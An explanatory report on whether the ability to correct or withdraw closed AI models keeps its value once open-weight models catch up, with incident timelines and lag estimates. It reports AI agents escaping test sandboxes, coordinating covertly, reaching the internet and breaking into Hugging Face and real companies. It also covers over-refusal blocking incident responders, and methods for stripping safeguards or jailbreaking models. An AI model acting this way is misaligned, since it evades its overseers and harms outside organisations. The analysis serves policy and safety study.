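# How much the reversibility of closed AI models is worth when open models catch up within months

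## What it means to reverse the release of an AI model

Reversing the release of an AI model means changing, restricting or withdrawing it after people have begun to use it. Whether a developer can do this depends on who holds the file that contains the model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can alter it overnight for every user, but once a company has let anyone download the model, neither the company nor anyone else can control all the copies. Safety researchers and governments often count reversibility among the advantages of keeping a model closed. That advantage looks smaller if a freely downloadable model can do the same things a few months later.

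### Weights, closed models and open-weight models

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long series of simple calculations. A model's weights are the numbers that determine those calculations. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, using a vast set of examples, until they hold what the model has learned. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. Anyone who obtains the trained weights and the code to run them has the model without paying that cost.

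A closed model's weights stay with the developer, and other people use the model through an app or through an interface that lets their own software send it requests (an API). An open-weight model, or open model for short, has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio and colleagues list seven arrangements, ranging from models that no outsider can use, through chat apps, APIs and services that let customers train a model further on the developer's servers, to downloadable weights and finally releases that also include the training data and code. Only one boundary on this scale matters for taking a model back. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places it at the point where the weights become public. After that point, the developer can no longer update filters, cut off access or shut the system down.

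Open-weight models are usually not fully open source, although many people call them that. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that most such releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Some also come with a licence that forbids certain uses, but a licence is a weak form of control. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open models, yet the paper cites allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes.

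### What only the developer of a closed model can do

Every request to a closed model passes through a service that the developer controls, which gives the developer most of its powers. It can record requests and look for patterns of abuse, verify customers' identities, and close the accounts of those who break the rules. It can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and add classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. These measures are usually called safeguards. If a danger comes to light after release, the developer can make a correction, which means tightening the safeguards, going back to an earlier version, or switching the model off in order to stop a harm.

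In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT app, by reverting to the previous version. Outside evaluators had found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a public library of models. If the same fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version, but the old copies would have kept working. When OpenAI released the model, it acknowledged in the *gpt-oss model card* that determined attackers could retrain it to get past its refusals or make it better at causing harm, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or "revoke access".

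The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put the loss in general terms in July 2026. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute names four things that a closed developer can do and that publication of the weights rules out permanently:

- detect and disrupt misuse
- improve safeguards as people find ways around them
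- control who has access
- withdraw the model.

Monitoring, classifiers and bans require control over access, which the developer loses when people can run the model on their own computers. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but users can leave them switched off. AISI still considers such filters somewhat useful against accidents and unsophisticated misusers. The effects of refusal training are in the weights and so are present in every copy, but further training removes them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards. Misusers don't each need the skill to do this, because one competent team can remove the safeguards and post the result for everyone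 else. Tse and colleagues deserve credit for spelling this out, since some of them work for Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes leading open models.

Some control remains after an open model is released. Many people use open models through a website or API instead of downloading them, and whoever runs that service can filter and monitor it like any closed developer. But this protects only the service. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that Z.ai can guard the version of its GLM-5.2 model that it hosts, but those protections are lost when someone runs the weights on other hardware. Platforms such as Hugging Face can also delete a model. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for many casual misusers, though a motivated person can still find a copy that someone saved or reposted.

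Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo an open release. An open developer therefore has to do its safety work before publication. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test what a hostile user could get out of the model by retraining it, or keep the model behind an API for a trial period. Permanence also has a benefit, which AISI notes: open models give users a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue.

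Developers don't have complete control over closed models either. Tse and colleagues note that customers allowed to train a hosted model further can override its guardrails, and that thieves may copy the weights. Correcting a model also doesn't undo what users have already obtained from it. If a model wrote working attack software on Monday, blocking such requests on Tuesday would not remove the software.

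### Out of the product, or out of the world

Reversing a model's release can mean two things, and much of the disagreement about the value of reversibility comes from confusing them. It can mean that a developer removes a capability from one product, or that nobody can get that capability from any model anymore.

The harm from GPT-4o came from the way one product treated its users, and it stopped when OpenAI changed the product. Suppose instead that a closed model turns out to be very good at breaking into computer networks. Its developer can make its own product safer by blocking such requests, but it has no authority over other developers, who have or will soon have the data, training methods and computing power to produce the same skill.

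Governments have more authority, but they too would struggle to recall a capability once it was in a published model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, a commentary in favour of mandatory safety reviews, concedes that many people think a ban on open weights would be unenforceable. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng: "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." Peng thinks a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers.

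In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Withholding a model is safer than correcting one after release in one respect, because the public doesn't use it while the developer is still finding out what is wrong with it. But withholding it keeps the capability out of only one company's products, and every other company is still free to build it.

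### The argument that a correction only buys time

The case against valuing reversibility highly starts from this gap between the product and the world. Set out in full, it goes like this:

1. A developer releases a closed model with a dangerous capability that its tests missed or underrated.
2. Some time later the developer learns of the danger. The time this takes is the discovery delay. The developer then corrects the model, and the capability disappears from the product or becomes much harder to reach.
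3. Months after the closed model's release, an open-weight model reaches the same capability. Its makers may have got there by their own work or by training on the closed model's outputs, or a thief may have published the closed model's weights. This moment is parity, and the time from the closed release to parity is the open-closed lag.
4. Nobody can withdraw the open model, and anyone can remove its safeguards.
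5. The people whom the correction had blocked switch to the open model.
6. So the capability never leaves the world. The correction held back harm from the day it took effect until parity, and after that it made no difference.

The period of protection is thus the open-closed lag minus the time the developer needs to discover the danger and correct it. If developers are slow to notice dangers and open models catch up quickly, there may be no protection left, because the capability will already be available to everyone when the correction arrives.

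Two of the premises are easier to doubt than the rest. One is that the open model has the same capability. Matching test scores are some evidence, but a criminal needs the model to work on a real task, which may be harder. The other is that blocked users switch to the open model. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and they expect the danger from these models to come mostly from well-resourced actors. If that is right, an unskilled misuser who loses access to a closed model may not find a replacement that is as easy to use, even at parity.

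Even if every premise holds, the correction may still have been valuable, depending on what people do with the extra time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same capabilities may become available without the same safeguards. A company that repairs a software flaw during those months is safe from attacks on that flaw even after open models catch up. If defenders have nothing useful to do in that time, the correction only postpones the harm. Defenders also get a head start only if the closed developer's safeguards and corrections keep attackers from using the new capability in the meantime, since otherwise both sides would get it on the same day.

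A similar argument applies to open releases, which researchers often judge by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Tse and colleagues say an open model adds very little risk if it only repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. Together, the two arguments let open developers excuse a release because closed models already offer the capability, and let closed developers excuse one because open models soon will. Bengio and colleagues warn that successive releases can add up to a substantial increase in risk even when each addition looks acceptable. When closed developers correct a release by blocking a capability, the next open model to have it adds more risk than it would have before.

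### Three kinds of harm

How far an open equivalent can undo a correction depends on where the harm comes from. One source is deliberate misuse by people who can switch to another tool, such as a criminal who has a model write malware or a terrorist who seeks its help with a pathogen. A product can also harm its own users without anyone intending it, as GPT-4o did with its flattery. The third source is the model itself, when it acts as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. An agent may delete a company's records when nobody asked it to or, in the worst case, evade the control of the people in charge of it. Using an agent to do damage on purpose counts as deliberate misuse.

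The argument that open models make reversal less valuable applies mainly to deliberate misuse, because someone who loses access to a closed model they were using to do harm will look for another tool, and may find an open model that works. Users harmed by a chatbot, or a company whose agent ran out of control, did not want the harm and have no reason to seek it from another model.

Open models can harm their own users or act harmfully themselves. Tse and colleagues describe how ordinary retraining, with no ill intent, can weaken a model's safety training, and how a flaw in one popular open model can spread to the many applications that other companies build on it. The host of a closed model can fix such a flaw for everyone at once, whereas a fix to an open model reaches only those who install it. They find no substantial evidence that open release increases the risk of loss of control compared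 with closed release, so they leave that risk out of their framework. Accidents with open models are additional harms to other people, and they don't bring back the harm that a closed developer has stopped among its own users. A correction therefore keeps its value for that kind of harm after open models catch up.

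## How a danger is discovered and corrected, and what comes too late

Each week a developer takes to notice a danger or decide how to respond leaves one week less for a correction to protect people before an open model catches up. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out an early plan for acting faster. The plan, which covered only closed models, was adapted from the way computer security teams respond to break-ins. A developer would prepare its tools and decide in advance who may use them, monitor the model, carry out a correction when something went wrong, and then repair the model and restore service. The tools ranged from blocking particular users to shutting the model down, with limits in between on its features, how often people could use it and what they could use it for.

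OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have since used most of these tools and published dates for several cases. A danger usually goes through the same steps: release, first harm, discovery, diagnosis, correction, and a check that the correction worked.

### A fast correction, step by step

The sycophantic GPT-4o update went through these steps in less than a week, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Employees watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could clearly see that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, which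 quickly reduced much of the problem.

On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that free users had the old version back and paying users were still waiting for it (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*). The episode lasted about five days, on a service with 500 million active users.

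OpenAI did most of the diagnosis afterwards. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together caused the fault. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI could act before it knew this, because engineers can restore a version that worked without understanding why the new one doesn't. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its review process for future releases.

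OpenAI had two advantages that developers often lack. Any user could see the fault in ordinary conversations, and a version without it was ready to use.

### Why discovery comes late

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

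Sometimes the danger does not yet exist when the developer runs its tests. People keep finding new ways to get more out of a released model, such as connecting it to other software, building an agent around it, searching automatically for better prompts, or using extra computation or further training. This is called elicitation. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a new method can arrive faster than developers can train a new model, which takes months. They give an invented example in which a company raises the hourly limit on customer requests to a model that it has tested and used safely for a long time. Agents that used to stall partway through each hour become practical, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company learns of this from journalists.

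Rare behaviour is also hard to find because tests cover far fewer conversations than real use does. Suppose a fault appears once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding it, but if 500 million users had one conversation each, it would appear about 500 times. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a real search for rare events. Anthropic and an outside company, Irregular, had been testing how well Claude models could break into computers in fictional exercises. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In three exercises, Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. One exercise used a fictional company that shared its name with a real website, and Claude attacked the real company.

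Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved. Someone who read 1,000 of those records at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one of the six. The earliest incidents dated from April 2026. Anthropic started the review on July 23, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident of its own, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. For most of the roughly three-month delay, then, Anthropic had the right records but nobody had looked at them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation records. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

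Deliberate misusers also hide what they are doing. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude Code, a tool with which Claude writes and runs programs, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic eventually detected the group because its activity was sustained, so a good deal of that activity had to happen before there was a pattern to detect.

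Anthropic has since found that the usual signs of a dangerous attacker have become less reliable. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled users used about 16 distinct attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is a poor guide to skill. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Anthropic identified the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators, so the sample leaves out any misuser who escaped both and can't show how long the most careful ones go unnoticed.

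A warning may also reach people who don't recognise its importance. The clearest example is OpenAI's 2026 incident, which its technical report describes in detail. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal software server, and by May 26 some had broken the rules by using that server to reach the internet. An internal team saw part of this. On June 27, a security alert led responders to a cybersecurity evaluation, but they advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The server failed on July 4, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI closed the routes it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

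The correction lasted one day, and on July 8 agents had a new way of exchanging messages and were on the public internet again. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, the model library, looking for material to help them solve their evaluation tasks. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI received another alert on July 19, this one about suspicious activity in its own systems, but did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20. It shut down most of the models involved by July 23 and the last known copy on July 29. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

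Both sets of incidents from the summer of 2026 happened in tests that the companies ran without their usual safeguards, and both companies believe those safeguards would have detected or blocked the behaviour in their public products. The incidents still help show how long discovery can take, because the companies needed weeks or months to discover them even though a company testing its own model has more information than one watching millions of customers.

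### What each tool can do

The fastest way to correct a danger completely is to switch the model off. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted organisations. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Willison (2026), a software developer who was sending Fable about one request a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

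Withdrawal therefore took less than five hours. All legitimate users also lost access to Fable until July 1, although Anthropic's other models remained available. This disruption discourages developers from withdrawing a model on weak evidence. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that customers come to depend on a model, and that a company that withdraws one out of caution may lose ground to less careful competitors.

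Restoring an earlier version is less disruptive, and with GPT-4o it took about a day. It works when the fault is new. If the danger lies in a capability that has grown with each version, the developer has to go back to a version without it, and customers lose the other improvements made since.

A filter update is more selective. In about two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. Fable passes blocked requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. But the 99% figure applies to one technique, and users keep inventing others. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that unlock a whole class of forbidden behaviour) in xAI's Grok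 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak for Fable by the end of June, but it thinks making a model fully robust is probably impossible.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, which means legitimate users are sometimes refused. It made this safety margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model, and the new classifier flags even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

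Closing an account affects far fewer people. A developer can act as soon as it knows which account to close, but finding all the accounts in a campaign takes longer. In the espionage case, Anthropic banned accounts over ten days as it identified them. Bans also miss people who use someone else's identity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole a company's key to an AI service (the code that identifies a paying customer's software) and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Disabling a stolen key also interrupts the work of the customer who owns it.

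Three weeks is a long time in such attacks. At one software company, the same extortionists went from first access to mass data theft within hours. At another, they used a single stolen credential to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Even a ban the next day would come too late to prevent the theft that led to it, though it may prevent the next one.

Rate limits can slow an attacker whom the developer hasn't yet identified. The espionage group's software sent several requests per second at its peak, which a strict limit would have prevented. In the invented example from O'Brien and colleagues, the company restores the old hourly limit for several months for everyone except approved customers in critical work, such as emergency services. These limits take effect quickly, but a patient attacker can stay below them or spread the work over many accounts, and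 honest customers with heavy workloads have to wait. A developer can also limit who gets access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This keeps out many misusers but also excludes most legitimate users.

Retraining is the slowest tool because it requires a diagnosis. At the end of August, Anthropic was still investigating why its models had behaved as they did in the incidents it found in July. It suspected that flawed training exercises that rewarded cheating were part of the cause. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 exercises that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and it misbehaved more than any of the publicly available models Anthropic compared it with. The experiment supports the suspicion but doesn't prove that the same cause produced the real incidents.

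Anthropic had begun repairing its training exercises before the July incidents. In April 2026 it froze changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. After the incidents it paused the riskier exercises for several weeks. Retraining can change how a model behaves everywhere, including in situations that no filter covers, but it can also introduce new faults. For example, GPT-4o became sycophantic when OpenAI retrained it.

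### When safeguards block the defenders

Strict safeguards hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. The company's staff wanted AI agents to work through a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, and they first sent the material to closed models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused a large part of the work.

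The team then ran GLM-5.2, the open model from Z.ai, on its own computers. The model reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the team's systems. Hugging Face advises other companies to make sure, before an attack, that they can run a capable model themselves. It adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

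Neither account connects the refusals to the classifier that Anthropic had added to Fable two weeks earlier, and Opus refused as well. The episode is evidence of the drawbacks of strict safeguards in general, and each wider filter adds to them. Some users stay with older models as a result. SC Media quotes Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, who still uses Opus 4.6 because the safeguards on newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of attack code.

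Because Hugging Face could use the open model, the refusals did it much less harm. Good open models thus reduce both the harm that a strict correction does to legitimate users and the protection it gives against misusers. They help only people who can run them, and Hugging Face, whose business is hosting models, was unusually well placed to do so.

### What remains after the correction

Some damage remained in each of the four cases below. In three of them, the developer discovered the problem about three days to three months after the first harm. The other case is the espionage campaign, and Anthropic has not published the date it began.

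| Case | Harm began | Discovered | Corrected | What could not be undone | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | By April 27, 2025 | System prompt changed April 27; return to the earlier version began April 28 and took about 24 hours | Conversations that users had already had, and whatever they did as a result | OpenAI |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Before mid-September 2025 (no exact date published) | Mid-September 2025 | Accounts banned over the following ten days | Data stolen from a handful of organisations; access apparently passed to other teams | Anthropic |
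| Unauthorised access by Claude models during tests | April 2026 (earliest incident) | July 23–24, 2026 | Cyber evaluations stopped July 23; resumed by August 31 with new controls | Credentials extracted; several hundred rows of company data exposed; malicious code run on 15 systems | Anthropic |
| Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents | July 11, 2026 (warning signs from May) | By Hugging Face before July 16; by OpenAI July 19–20 | Evaluation blocked July 20; models shut down July 23–29 | Credentials and some private data taken; four private code repositories copied | OpenAI |

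Victims can repair some of the damage from stolen data. Hugging Face cancelled and replaced the credentials the agents had taken, making the stolen copies useless. People cannot replace their identities as easily, and a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. The extortionists who used the stolen key belonged to a wider collective whose members took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They put it on a public website to force the company to pay, and banning their accounts did not recover the data. Intruders can also leave a way to return. In the espionage campaign, Claude created a hidden user account on one victim's system.

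Published attack software is easier to deal with, provided that someone finds it. During one of Anthropic's tests, Claude uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. An exploit, a program that takes advantage of a particular software flaw, also becomes much less useful once people install a patch for that flaw, though anyone who doesn't install it remains vulnerable. After OpenAI's agents broke through JFrog's software, JFrog worked with OpenAI on patches.

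Injury to people is the hardest to measure. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling", which prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o update. Nobody has established how much of this injury came from the few days the faulty update was in use. Restoring the old version ended users' exposure to the faulty one but could not reverse decisions they had already made on its advice.

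Correcting one model has no effect on knowledge that has already spread. Answers already collected from a closed model can even be used to train another. Attackers also learn methods from one another. The espionage group's way of working was new to Anthropic in September 2025, but a year later the company had seen it among every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals.

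### Methods that carry over to open models

A method for getting more capability out of a closed model may also work on open models that anyone can already download. The lag between closed and open models then gives no protection, because nobody has to wait for a new open model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model must score 100 on some scale to carry out a dangerous attack. The best closed model scores 90 and the best open model 80, a gap that open models usually take six months to close. Then someone invents an agent framework that adds 20 points to any model. The closed model now scores 110 and the open model 100, so both become dangerous on the same day, and the closed developer can block the framework only on its own service. If the framework had added only 15 points, the open model would have stayed below the threshold, and the lag would still have protected people. The danger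 therefore depends on how large the improvement is compared with the gap between the models, and on whether weaker models benefit as much as stronger ones.

Many methods will probably carry over to open models. The espionage group's framework was ordinary software that ran outside the model and connected Claude to standard security tools through a publicly available protocol. Anthropic notes that the group's own code mainly joined existing parts together. Free packages such as PentAGI now provide much of the same functionality. Switching models can also be quick. Hugging Face moved its log analysis from closed models to GLM-5.2 in the middle of an investigation, though reading logs is a different task from breaking into a network.

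The evidence for attacks is thinner. Anthropic documented the espionage group's methods spreading among people who were misusing Claude, which shows methods passing between attackers, not from closed models to open ones. The Fable case allows a more direct comparison of closed and open models. Anthropic gave other models the task from the Amazon report and found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same software flaws. Kimi could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them, as could every other model Anthropic tried. The new classifier therefore kept Fable from doing something people could already do with an open model. But the task was fairly easy, and the Amazon technique had not unlocked the advanced abilities that set Mythos apart, so the comparison is no evidence that Kimi could match those abilities.

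Open models may also need less elicitation in one respect, because people don't always have to get past a refusal. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it.

Anthropic now proposes to consider existing alternatives when deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak. Its draft scale covers how many kinds of attack the jailbreak makes possible, how much work it takes to use, how easily others could find it, and how much it adds to what users can already do with widely available tools, including weaker AI models. A jailbreak that gives people only what they can get elsewhere would score low on the last of these.

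A developer that learns of a new method before it becomes public can gain some time by keeping the details private while it corrects its own model. Anthropic has set up a programme through which researchers can report jailbreaks of Fable confidentially, so that it can review them before others learn of them. Secrecy provides a delay that the lag between models does not. It gains no time when attackers invented the method themselves, because they can try it on an open model as soon as the closed developer shuts them out.

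## How far open models trail closed ones

If no open model can yet do what a misuser wants, one who loses access to a closed model has to wait until an open model can. Published estimates of this wait range from about two months to ten. If a developer took three months to notice a danger, roughly as long as Anthropic took with its models' break-ins in 2026, a correction would come too late if the wait were two months, but would still give about seven months of protection if it were ten.

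### Counting the days

Researchers estimate the open-closed lag with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that they give to many models and score in the same way. They take an open model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the days between the two releases. If closed models first reach a level of capability L on the date C(L), and open models first reach it on the date O(L), then:

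lag(L) = O(L) − C(L)

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far leading open models released since May 2024 trail closed ones, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, on September 1. It was still the best open model on December 3, by which time 93 days had passed since a closed model first reached 337.

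The lag that matters for reversibility is 64 days. Anthropic could correct Fable 5.1 at any time, but from November 4 anyone could download a model at the same level. The other 29 days reflect only that no better open model had come out in the meantime.

Even the 64-day figure can mislead, because it is the shortest of the waits that ended on November 4. A new open model passes many score levels at once, and closed models reached the lower ones earlier. Claude Fable 5, for example, reached 323 on June 9. If no other open model reached 323 before Kimi K3.1 Pro, the wait for that level was 148 days. A dangerous capability can lie at any level, so measuring the lag only at an open model's top score tends to understate it.

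Averages can also understate the lag because they include only the levels that open models have already matched. Suppose closed models acquire four dangerous skills on January 1. Open models match three of them after two, three and four months, but still haven't matched the fourth by the end of November. The three completed waits average three months, but the fourth has already lasted eleven, so the average for all four will be at least five. A developer who corrects a model today wants to know how long open models will take to learn a skill they don't yet have, and an average of past waits leaves out the skills that are taking longest.

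### General capability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on the index. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

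The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months.

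The gap in points gives an even longer lag. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. At that rate, closed models take about seven months to gain 8 points. The index can thus give a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on the method. Six months is a better estimate of when open models catch up, but four is a cautious assumption for someone who fears that they already have.

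Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The data come from METR, which measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could, and the length for closed models had been doubling every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is 0.8 doublings, which takes 4.4 months at that rate.

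A lag measured in months can also be misleading. If closed models began to double their task length every three months, the same factor of 1.74 would correspond to a lag of only 2.4 months. The lag would have almost halved, even though the gap in capability was the same.

### Computer attacks

Of the dangerous fields, cybersecurity has the most measurements. AISI tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks that each required a particular skill, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a code. The tasks ranged from ones suited to someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security to ones suited to an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier.

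AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models for cyberattacks even when it was new.

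AISI estimates from these results that the lag is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The upper end comes from the simulated network, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. A model may also stall on the network because it plans poorly, even if it has the necessary hacking skills. But a criminal who wants a model to carry out a whole attack needs it to plan well and hack well, so the network resembles the real danger more closely than the short tasks do.

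The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result for short cyber tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model's cyber skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its general capability level with that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI used a method from school testing that estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every task together. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is:

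P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the task succeeds half the time. The method can compare models that were not all given the same tests.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before its weights were due to be released (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one test, ExploitBench, a model has to build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

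Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind closed models on Raschka's general index when its weights came out. But it would have been little help to an attacker who needed arbitrary code execution in Chrome, because it lacked that particular skill.

In the network test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Even a one-in-ten success rate can be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, because ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. Real networks would be harder to attack, since the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

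Epoch estimates that open models trail by longer in cyber skills than in general capability. Its cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build attacks from known flaws. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model on the index in October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with 160 points. Among closed models, GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, followed in April by GPT-5.5 with 162 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with 165. Epoch concluded that open models were 6 to 7 months behind, though it warned that some scores came from only a few tests.

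Those months are counted up to October, so they correspond to Raschka's 93 days, not to the 64. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Closed models had passed 160 points between early March and late April, so the lag at the announcement was roughly four to five months. Measured to the announcement, Epoch's result agrees well with AISI's. However, the gap between the best open and closed models was still widening in October, because the best closed models had reached 171 points.

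A separate set of 291 cyber tasks from Lyptus Research put open models about 5.7 months behind, as The Decoder reported.

### Why the estimates disagree

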